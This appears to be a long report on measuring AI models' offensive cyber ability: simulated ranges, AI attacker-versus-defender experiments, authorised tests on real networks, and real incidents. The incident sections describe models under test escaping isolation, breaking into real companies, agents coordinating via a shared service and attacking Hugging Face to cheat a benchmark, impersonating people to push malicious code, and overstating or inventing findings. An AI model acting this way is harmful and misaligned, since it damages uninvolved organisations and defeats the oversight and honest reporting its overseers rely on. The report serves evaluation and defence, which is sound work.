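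Leaving out some features of real networks could have made Zero Energy either easier or harder to attack. It has no real users, no cloud services and little of the old equipment that accumulates in a company. Users and old equipment mostly help an attacker, so leaving them out probably made the range harder to attack than many real networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also thought the range might be more secure than many real networks. The effect of leaving out cloud services is harder to judge. Most organisations now use an outside provider to manage logins and much of their security, so an attacker would face different weaknesses and possibly different defenders.

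AISI tested the models with their safeguards against cyberattacks disabled. This is the right way to measure ability, but the results would overstate the danger from the public versions to the extent that those safeguards work.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments on two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a military organisation. In each experiment, an AI attacker and an AI defender worked on the same network at the same time. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company. Others work for universities in Naples and Linz, a Korean laboratory and CYBER RANGES, the company that supplied the two simulated networks.

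The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known government-linked hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, Alias Robotics' own security model. The defender had access to the network's logs and security alerts, and a 30-minute head start to change passwords, tighten settings and add firewall rules. After that, it watched for signs of an intrusion and could block addresses, lock accounts and shut off services. Each experiment lasted about six hours, including the head start.

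Balassone and colleagues counted the network as compromised if the attacker gained administrator control of the Windows domain or took over at least three machines by moving between them. The attacker met that standard in all ten experiments on the company range, taking over between two and twelve machines each time, and in none of the ten on the military range. The outcome did not depend on which hacking group the attacker imitated or which model defended.

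The experiments don't establish that AI defenders can protect a well-designed network but not an ordinary one, because all of them had a defender. Without matching runs on undefended ranges, the attacker's failures on the military range could be due to the defender, the network's layout or a lack of time.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests that the layout and the time limit mattered a great deal. Without any defender, an AI attacker needed about four hours to fully compromise a company range and about 48 hours in total for a military one. In the new experiments, attackers had five and a half hours. From those figures alone, one would expect them to win on the first range and fail on the second. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have changed nothing, since the attackers on the military range had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans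 well before the end. That is reasonable evidence that those particular runs had stalled, but a fresh run might have found something new. Runs of the same length without a defender would have settled the question.

The earlier work did include undefended runs, and adding an AI defender reduced the attackers' success by between 0% and 55%, depending on the conditions. An evaluator therefore can't estimate attackers' success on a defended range by subtracting a fixed amount from their score on an undefended one.

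Defensive tools can also help the attacker. In eight of the ten experiments on the company range, the attacker took over Velociraptor, a program that the defender used to inspect and manage the computers, and controlled the compromised machines through it. The descriptions of the hacking groups had not suggested this. Security software often has extensive rights on every machine it protects, so an intruder who takes it over gains those rights. A range without defensive tools leaves out both this danger and the protection the tools provide.

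An AI defender is also an imperfect substitute for a security team. On a simulated network, it can change every password and block any suspicious address without stopping anyone from working. A real team has to keep the business running, so it may hesitate to shut down an important server over one ambiguous alert. But it may also know the network far better than a model that first saw it half an hour before the attack. The first difference favors the AI defender and the second favors the real team, and the experiments can't show which is larger.

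Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, which had no defenders, yet it won every time on a company range that had one. Based only on the presence of a defender, one would have expected the opposite. But the scaffolds and definitions of success also differed, and taking over three machines is much easier than completing a 32-step theft of data.

### Commercial security software

Balassone and colleagues used tools that anyone can download. Many companies instead buy EDR from a large supplier, and these products increasingly make decisions by themselves. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) studied how this affects experiments. They set up a practice Windows network, protected it with Microsoft Defender XDR and attacked it with NodeZero, a commercial program that automates penetration tests. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller one from Cisco, took turns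 configuring the defences.

This experiment tested the defending models, so it provides no success rate for AI attackers, but it does show why such a rate would be hard to measure. The EDR product's behaviour changed during the test period. If an evaluator tested one attacking model on Monday and another on Thursday, the second might do worse only because the software had become stricter in between. Simulated defences and open-source tools don't reveal this problem, because the researchers control how they behave.

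Prinos and Brush also found it difficult to tell whether a rule set by the AI defender had stopped an attack or the product had blocked it on its own. They recommend tracing each block to a specific rule, but the product's records are designed for investigating incidents and are poorly suited to scientific measurement.

Testers comparing attacking models can guard against changes in the product by interleaving the runs, so that every model faces it on the same days, and by repeating some early runs at the end to see whether the results have shifted. This would protect the ranking of the models, but it would not give a lasting estimate of their success rates, because the product will keep changing after the test. AISI's result with automated endpoint protection has the same limitation. It shows that the models could work around one set of defences as it stood in November 2026, but the supplier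 may since have made those defences better at recognising what the models did.

### From one network to others

As with the 12 machines, repeated runs reduce the effect of luck but provide little evidence about other targets. The 23 successes on Zero Energy make it very likely that either Astra model would succeed again if AISI reran the test unchanged, but they all come from one network.

Even if Zero Energy had been chosen at random from all the company networks in a country, a model that solved it would have one success in a sample of one, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of networks it could solve would run from 2.5% to 100%. Solving ten out of ten randomly chosen networks would raise the lower bound to 69%, and twenty out of twenty would raise it to 83%. Zero Energy took five months to build, so evaluators are unlikely to have twenty ranges of that quality soon. They may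 learn more from ten networks that are quicker to build and differ in important ways than from another hundred runs on one elaborate network.

The experiments with AI defenders show how much the choice of range matters. Claude Opus 4.6 won all ten runs on the company range and none on the military range. A team with only one of these ranges would have seen the same outcome in all ten runs and reported that the model always beats an AI defender, or that it always loses to one. Either conclusion would have been wrong about the other network.

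Ranges can also resemble one another more than real networks do. SpecterOps helped design and build The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy, according to AISI's acknowledgement in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* and the accounts of the later test. Experienced designers are an advantage, but they are likely to include the weaknesses and defences they know best. Success on three ranges from the same designers is therefore weaker evidence than success on three networks that unrelated teams built for their own purposes.

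Comparing a real network directly with the range is often more useful than treating the range as a sample of real networks. If a company's network is laid out much like Zero Energy but has weaker controls and no one monitoring it at night, a model that solved Zero Energy would probably succeed there too. The argument is much weaker when the company has defenses the range lacked, because one additional control can block the only route a model can find, and an active security team can stop an attack that would otherwise have worked. The comparison hardly applies to a company whose accounts and data are mostly in the cloud.

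Failures on simulated networks are harder to generalize to real ones than successes are. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI designed that range to be well defended, and many real networks are not. A company reassured by Sol's failure would be assuming that its own network is at least as secure. Failure on The Last Ones would be more reassuring, because that network was small and weakly defended. Even then, the reassurance would apply only to companies whose networks have no easier way in that the range left out, and only against attackers whose budget is no larger than the test allowed.

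## Authorised tests on real systems

A few organisations have let AI models look for weaknesses in systems in daily use, or in close copies of them. These systems have weaknesses that nobody put there deliberately, unlike simulated networks, whose builders choose most of the weaknesses and defences. Apart from real attacks, these tests are the most direct evidence of how models perform outside simulations, although they took place under rules that an intruder would not have to follow.

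### A route that nobody planted

The closest real counterpart to a privilege escalation benchmark is AISI's test of its own research platform, which runs on rented cloud computers. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week search for misconfigurations using several leading models. The attacking model started with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine. It had to gain rights that researchers do not have, reach other people's data or steal login credentials. The task resembles the one on a single-vulnerability machine, except that nobody knew whether it could be done.

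The target was a staging copy, a duplicate of the live platform on which engineers test changes before releasing them. It had no real data or users, so an accident would have done little harm. It had the same defences and detection systems as the live platform, and AISI says the flaws applied equally to both.

Several models found and exploited critical flaws that AISI had not known about. One was a misconfiguration in the barriers between users. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to gain extra rights and reach other people's work and data, without those people having to click on anything. One model found this route for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

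This is good evidence for a threshold claim, since it shows that at least one current model can escalate its privileges on a real platform where nobody planted a flaw. It also shows that a model can connect several steps without being told they belong together, which AI agents are known to struggle with. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of credentials, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack.

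AISI does not name the models or report how many runs failed, so the test does not give a success rate, and £150 may be the price of a lucky run. But the whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens, enough for six or seven runs at £150 each, so there cannot have been dozens of failures at that price.

Detection depended heavily on the monitoring product. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected network traffic. Two companies with the same misconfiguration could therefore face different risks. AISI does not report how early the alerts came or how quickly someone would have acted on them, so it is unclear whether the more advanced system would have protected AISI's data.

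### Reading code and attacking live systems

AISI also gave a coding agent the platform's private source code and asked it to act as a security reviewer. This method took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical". An experienced engineer then found that many of the problems were less serious than reported, or not exploitable at all. Some were deliberate compromises by AISI, and other parts of the code already blocked some of the rest. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method ended up taking the most human time.

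The UK government has tried code review on a larger scale. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study from June 2026, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI to search their published code. The teams spent £13,000 on tokens and reported 407 findings, or about £32 per finding. The worst flaws could have let outsiders bypass a login, see private data or run code on government systems. One would have let an outsider run code on an automated system that supports an important digital service, and possibly steal the credentials stored there. The organisations have fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that any of the 407 had been exploited.

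The code was public, so these models started with the same access as anyone on the internet. But they read the code and did not attack the running services, so no defence could stop them and no alarm could go off. Teams already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections against them, so not all 407 findings would let an attacker in. The case study does not report how many false candidates people rejected.

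The Coordination Centre warns that a model with a high benchmark score will not necessarily find and fix real vulnerabilities. It also concludes that many leading models and those just behind them scan code about equally well when the surrounding process is well designed. One team used six AI stages, each of which challenged the previous one's conclusions. Another ran conventional scanning tools first and had models investigate the results. If the Centre is right, a security team would gain more from designing the process well than from picking the top-ranked model. The evidence is informal, since each team built its own tools and changed them from week to week, and it may not apply to models that attack alone.

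Two accounts of a test of Anthropic's Mythos model on classified American systems differ on whether it broke in or may only have found vulnerabilities. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, who told a hearing in June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to the head of the NSA. An unnamed official told the news agency that the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Neither account gives the model's starting access, the defences or the number of systems, so the test is of little use for estimating a success rate.

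### AI agents and professionals on the same network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test on a production network. Ten professionals and several AI agents searched the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 computers and devices, most of them running Unix-type systems such as Linux. They all started with a student's account and looked for as many vulnerabilities as they could, rather than trying to reach a particular machine or file.

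The professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work over four days. The researchers built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate checker tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for how technically difficult it was to find and exploit.

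The table also gives scores on Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag tasks.

| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Severity points | Total points | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 44 | 111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 95.2 | – |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 38.6 | – |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 13 | 25.4 | – |
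| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 23.6 | 35% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 19.4 | 45.9% |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second on severity points alone, without the points for difficulty. Difficulty points are a questionable measure of danger, because a criminal gains nothing extra from a difficult attack.

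The Cybench scores would have predicted these results poorly. With GPT-5 as the model, ARTEMIS and the simpler CyAgent scaffold had almost the same Cybench score, and Lin and colleagues attribute the small gap to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as many points as CyAgent and found two critical flaws, while CyAgent found none. A likely reason is that short exercises don't show whether a system can keep working productively for hours. CyAgent ended its own run in just under two hours, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did so in under 20 minutes. Of the two CyAgent versions, the one using GPT-5 scored higher on Cybench and the one using Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher on the network, but each ran only once, so luck could easily explain the reversal.

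Three other AI systems found no vulnerabilities. Two refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models without a refusal, and the third stalled while exploring the network. A score of zero in such a test can therefore result from an unsuitable scaffold, which an attacker could replace.

People and agents often missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows computer through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, struggled with the page, reported some minor configuration faults in the same product, and moved on. The best professionals were also more likely to use one success to get deeper into the network, which is usually the goal of a real attack, whereas ARTEMIS tended to submit a finding and start on something else.

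ARTEMIS's reliance on text commands helped it elsewhere. Six professionals broke into a server through its management page, but no professional got into an older server with the same weakness, because modern browsers would not open its outdated page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in with a text-based tool. ARTEMIS also followed up several leads at once, while one professional noted a promising server and never went back to it.

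Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each at least once, mostly when the hints were fairly specific. With vague hints, it often reported something else on the same computer and moved on. This matches what Probst and colleagues saw on the 12 machines, where recognising the flaw was a bigger obstacle than exploiting it.

The university had firewalls, monthly vulnerability scans and, on its more sensitive systems, EDR. But the IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that the defences would otherwise have blocked. The results therefore show what the agents could find when nobody stopped them. Even the lowest-scoring professional found a critical flaw that gave system-level or administrator access, so breaking into at least one system was not very hard. The models tested date from 2025 and are much weaker than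 the ones that later completed AISI's ranges, so a current model would probably find more.

McKerchar, in *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here’s what it found*, describes a later test on a production network under similar conditions. The security company Sophos gave OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, attack tools and access to one of its older office networks. The agent produced 23 findings that Sophos considered worth acting on. It also helped the testers map the network's Active Directory in three hours, a job that usually took them three days.

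Sophos chose a network that its own testers had not attacked for a while, so that the agent would have a decent chance of finding something. The agent worked from detailed instructions based on the team's own procedures, and a person had to approve some of its actions. The agent did not try to hide, and it set off many alerts, which was acceptable in a test but might have ended a real attack early. The models regularly refused instructions, though the team could mostly work around this. The test shows that an agent can speed up a skilled team on a network that has not been tested recently, but not how far the agent would get alone.

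### Real products with no planted flaws

Tests on an organisation's own network are hard to repeat because the owner fixes the flaws afterwards. Irregular tries to avoid this problem by testing models on real products in its own laboratory. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, Irregular spent six months building its benchmark, FrontierCyber, and published the design in June 2026.

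Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges on physical phones, routers, databases and other widely used software. The products keep their usual defences where the laboratory set-up allows it. Irregular sets the model's starting access, its tools and a goal, such as reading a private message or running code on a server. It plants no flaws and does not tell the model how to reach the goal. The model proves success by recovering a hidden value that it could reach only by meeting the goal. Some challenges use current versions of a product, and the model must find a new flaw. Others use older versions with a publicly known flaw that the model must turn into a working attack.

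Nobody knows the solution to a challenge in advance, so Irregular has to estimate its difficulty. It uses features such as the strength of the defences, the likely number of steps and how closely experts have already examined the code. It then rates each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite, and compares these ratings with what models achieve.

Models also earn credit for getting part of the way. On one phone, Irregular installed an app with a unique name, which a web browser should not be able to see. If a model with only browser access mentions the name, it has probably got past one of the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal. Partial credit makes the benchmark more informative than an all-or-nothing test such as Zero Energy.

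In September 2026, Irregular published results for two OpenAI models on the same version of the benchmark.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

GPT-6 Astra clearly did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results cast doubt on the difficulty estimates. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard ones than of the Medium ones. If the estimates had been accurate, both models' success rates should have fallen from each level to the next. Challenges that look hard to an expert may not be hard for a model, or some of the differences may be luck, so solving a "Hard" challenge is not yet a reliable sign of a particular level of ability. The total is a more reliable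 way to compare the two models because it doesn't depend on the labels.

GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown flaws. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network run commands on it and read whatever the database program could read. Another let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. These findings apply more widely than a break-in at one university. Any organisation that runs the same version of the database in the same configuration has the same flaw, so testing one copy partly tests the others.

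However, the results depend heavily on how the target is configured. GPT-6 Astra also found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that normally confines such code. A real attacker would need a second flaw to get past it. Irregular concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully.

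That failure would only partly reassure a company, because GPT-6 Astra got through the hardened Zero Energy network in every completed run, and intruders can often avoid the best-protected product by using a stolen password or a badly configured router. FrontierCyber's published challenges also have no staff who might notice an attack, although Irregular plans versions in which models must avoid setting off alerts.

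### Reports of flaws that don't exist

On a test machine, a model can usually tell whether it has succeeded, but real systems often give less obvious feedback. At the university, a server rejected the default passwords ARTEMIS tried and sent it back to the login page. ARTEMIS mistook the response for a success and reported that it had logged in. A person looking at the page would have seen at once that the login had failed.

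Of the 41 reports from the AI systems in the table, 14 were invalid or duplicates, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, an account of tests that the cloud security company ran with Irregular, likewise says that without a hidden string to confirm success, agents tended to report false flaws and exaggerate the severity of minor ones. A capture-the-flag score can therefore miss a weakness that matters on real systems, because the hidden string does some of the checking that the model would otherwise have to do itself.

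Agreement between models cannot safely replace a practical test. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to find objections, all agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

False reports have become much less common in the best systems. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI's record at finding software flaws and collects the share of reports that maintainers or independent experts confirmed.

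| Source of the reports | Date | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data | 2025 | About 5% |
| XBOW, a commercial AI tester (886 reports) | Mid-2025 | 72% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (1,752 findings) | May 2026 | 90.6% |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial AI tester | Around May 2026 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with a published scaffold | October 2026 | 94.5% |

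The figures are an imperfect measure of progress. The curl figure includes whatever people chose to send in, often hoping for a reward, whereas the others come from organised systems that may discard doubtful findings before anyone sees them. A system can also raise its share of correct reports by reporting only the flaws it rates most likely to be real. Lbath and colleagues use this measure because nobody knows how many flaws a system missed in real software. They leave out network configuration, which has no comparable check of correctness, so the figures do not cover flaws like the one in AISI's cloud platform.

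False reports affect defenders and attackers differently. A company has to pay someone to examine each one, and curl's maintainers closed their reward programme after AI-written submissions overwhelmed it. An attacker can try the supposed flaw and move on if it doesn't work, though each failed attempt takes time and may set off an alert. A model that produces many false reports could therefore be a poor tool for defenders and still be dangerous to a company with weak monitoring.

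### What an unknown number of flaws does to a score

An evaluator can check the flaws a model reports on a real system but can't list the ones it missed. The university results suggest that many were missed. The ten professionals made 69 valid reports, which covered 49 different flaws. Eight people reported the same flaw and six reported another, but the other 47 flaws averaged only about 1.2 reports each. Most flaws were reported only once, so another tester would probably find new ones. We know how the agents compared with these ten people, but not what share of the network's flaws anyone found.

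Even simple practice targets can have more vulnerabilities than their designers intended. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) included one capture-the-flag challenge among its targets. Players are usually scored only on whether they find the hidden string, but security researchers documented 20 vulnerabilities in the challenge. Most of the team works for Ethiack, a Portuguese security company.

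Conde and colleagues point out that an incomplete list can also make a good tester look unreliable, because automatic scoring counts a model's report of a real flaw as false if the flaw isn't on the list. They recommend that experts regularly review the unmatched reports, add any real flaws to the list and recalculate every system's score.

They also found that no AI system caught all 108 known flaws across three practice applications in a single run. Combining three runs nearly doubled the share of flaws that one system found, and most of its reports were still correct. A second system with the same underlying model also found more flaws, but its false reports accumulated. The single runs at the university therefore probably understate what the same agents could have found with more attempts, and an attacker can run a model repeatedly.

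### What the owner's permission changes

In these studies, only AISI, the university and Sophos let agents attack their own networks or cloud platforms under published conditions. The agents found real flaws at all three. If the three had been picked at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of organisations where an agent would find a real flaw would be 29% to 100%. They were not, and it is unclear which way the selection biases the result. Organisations that volunteer probably have better security staff than most, which would make their systems harder to attack, but Sophos picked a network where it expected the agent to succeed.

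Authorisation also let the agents at Sophos and the university carry on after setting off alarms, so their findings don't measure how many unauthorised attacks would have succeeded.

Other rules make the tests harder than a real attack. The university study banned phishing and anything that might lock accounts, interrupt services or destroy data. Phishing is one of the most common ways into real organisations, and a criminal may want to cause disruption. Researchers also watched the agents at all times and could stop them. Lin and colleagues calculated that ARTEMIS cost between $18 and $59 an hour, which covers the use of the models but not the people who supervised them.

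Time limits also matter. The professionals at the university had ten hours, while Lin and colleagues say that most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The study doesn't show whether a longer test would have favoured people, who could have used the time to investigate further, or agents, which can work through the night.

The owners' repairs also make it hard to measure progress, because a newer model that attacked the university's network would face a different target. FrontierCyber can keep an old version of a product, but the test still becomes easier once someone publishes the flaw. Irregular therefore compares models only when it tests them on the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

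An organisation could regain some control over test conditions by saving a private staging copy of a vulnerable system before fixing the flaw. It could then run each new model against the copy many times, with and without a team responding to alerts, and run the same models on single-flaw machines to see whether the results agree. This would still test only one organisation's system, but the repeated runs would give a success rate, which none of the tests on real networks has yet provided.

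## Incidents and attacks on systems outside the laboratory

In the authorised tests, the owners knew that an AI agent was working on their systems. In 2026, several AI companies and AISI disclosed that models under test had also attacked people and organisations that had not consented. People have also deliberately used AI agents to attack organisations. These cases help show whether ability shown in tests carries over to production systems whose defenders have had no warning.

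### Real companies mistaken for test targets

Most of the known break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built to test models for AI companies. The exercises should have been cut off from the internet, but Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that some models accidentally had access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Anthropic's models had to break into a fictional organisation's computer. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. Some models couldn't reach the fictional target and attacked a real company instead.

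Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents in July and a fourth in September (Anthropic, 2026). Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, by Griffin and Metz, describes a break-in by a Meta model, and CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* covers one by OpenAI's models.

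| Model under test | What it entered | How it got in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Outside organisations' systems | Not published |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Basic weaknesses |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's database | Login credentials leaked by the company's malware scanner |
| Internal Anthropic model | A company's web application | Exposed credentials and a well-known type of database attack |
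| Gemini, version not named | Three companies | Guessed passwords in one case, publicly exposed credentials in two |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | An outside service | An undisclosed vulnerability |
| OpenAI models, not named | A real website | An undisclosed weakness, and credentials for the site |

Many of these weaknesses resemble the ones in the 12-machine benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run. The incidents were break-ins from outside, whereas in the benchmark the model starts with an account on the machine. Noticing a credential and trying it is useful in both cases. The incidents are good evidence that models can exploit simple mistakes on production systems as well as on test machines.

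These incidents are weaker evidence of how AI performs against well-defended companies, because the published accounts do not describe the victims' defences in any detail. An Irregular spokesperson said that the Meta case did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action". Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, yet when Anthropic published its July report, neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had detected the activity. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and Irregular alerted Google and Meta.

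The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, much longer than a test with a 60-step limit. Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It decided early on to publish a malicious software package for the fictional company to install, then took over 1,300 actions to get the email account it needed to register as a publisher. Single-flaw machines don't have such obstacles. The public software registry removed the package within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

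Anthropic first said that its models had attacked real companies because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The revised explanation matters for judging whether models will respect limits, but not how capable they are, since the systems they entered were real either way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

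OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest incident, which arose during a July test of several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had isolated the agents from the internet and meant to isolate them from one another. But the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a shared service for downloading software to reach the internet. They also used the service to leave one another messages.

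The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how to cheat on the benchmark. They started with login credentials that users had exposed publicly and combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator access across several clusters (groups of linked computers) in less than 13 hours.

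Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, though not in time to prevent it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses AI to sort through security alerts. The attackers had moved through the network over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Some controls also blocked an attempt by an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to extend its access from one worker to the wider cluster.

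OpenAI was slower to understand what had happened. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on its internal network on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. OpenAI did not begin the investigation that uncovered its role until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. An alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network prompted that investigation.

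Inside that network, agents also escalated their privileges using a type of attack that the 12-machine benchmark leaves out. They recognised that a machine's kernel had a recently published flaw, adapted an existing exploit and gained full administrator control. A model's benchmark score therefore does not directly measure its ability to carry out this type of attack, which worked on a production system.

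The attack is strong evidence that AI agents can combine several flaws, including new ones, against a monitored company, but weaker evidence about what one agent can do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that by pooling their work, the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. A benchmark that scores each agent separately can't measure this effect, so it may understate what an attacker running hundreds of cooperating agents could do.

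The benchmark results would also have been misleading. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so many of the agents that helped to break into a real company were failing their assigned task. Some of the tasks may be impossible, and failing an impossible task is little evidence of low ability. Even so, an evaluator who saw only the failures would have had no reason to expect the break-in.

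### Attacks that failed at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two cyber ranges. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 harmful actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

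In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm from the agents' actions, though some had a limited effect.

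The harmful activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

This incident is useful because AISI reported the failures. People who read the code carefully stopped the worst attempts, though AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. A single-flaw machine has nobody who could be deceived or become suspicious, so it can't show whether a model would get past such people. The 21% and 3% measure how often each model attacked someone outside the exercise, not how often it succeeded. They depend on the model's willingness to break rules as well as its skill.

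### Deliberate attacks with AI agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented malicious campaign, carried out that year by a group that Anthropic believes, with high confidence, was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

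Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the hands-on work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to start exploiting a weakness and which data to take. The estimate doesn't measure how important each part of the work was, so the AI could have done 90% of it and still needed those human decisions to succeed.

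Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Agents made similar false reports in the authorised tests, so this weakness also carried over to real attacks. The best systems now make far fewer false reports of software flaws.

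Outsiders have trouble checking this account because Anthropic published few technical details. Anthropic could see only what the group did through Claude, so it may have missed attacks the group made by other means.

There is also evidence that AI helps people prepare attacks. Bonifield (2026), in *Google stopped a zero-day hack that it says was developed with AI*, reports that Google stopped an attack based on a previously unknown flaw. Google's researchers suspected that an AI had helped write the code, partly because it contained an invented severity score. The incident is not evidence that a model can choose a target and break in by itself.

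### The missing denominator

A single break-in proves that a model could get into that system with that set-up. To estimate how often it would succeed, we also need the number of attempts. If every success became public and every failure stayed secret, the public record would show a 100% success rate whether the true rate was 90% or 0.01%.

The record of successes is incomplete too. Attackers have no reason to report their successes, and victims can't report intrusions they haven't noticed. AI companies don't always disclose the cases they know about. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) says Google disclosed its incident only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Google said disclosure was unnecessary because the model did no damage and stopped once it realised its mistake.

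The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company searches for them. Anthropic's first review missed the runs that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Incident counts are therefore a poor way to compare how dangerous different companies' models are.

A few reports do give a denominator, but each measures something different.

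| Result | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 company entered out of about 9,000 targets scanned | 0.01% | How often a broad search led to a break-in |
| 1 security company entered out of 15 systems that ran a malicious package | 7% | How often one attack gave the model usable credentials |
| "Small number" entered out of roughly 30 organisations | Unknown | How often people using AI got into targets they had chosen |
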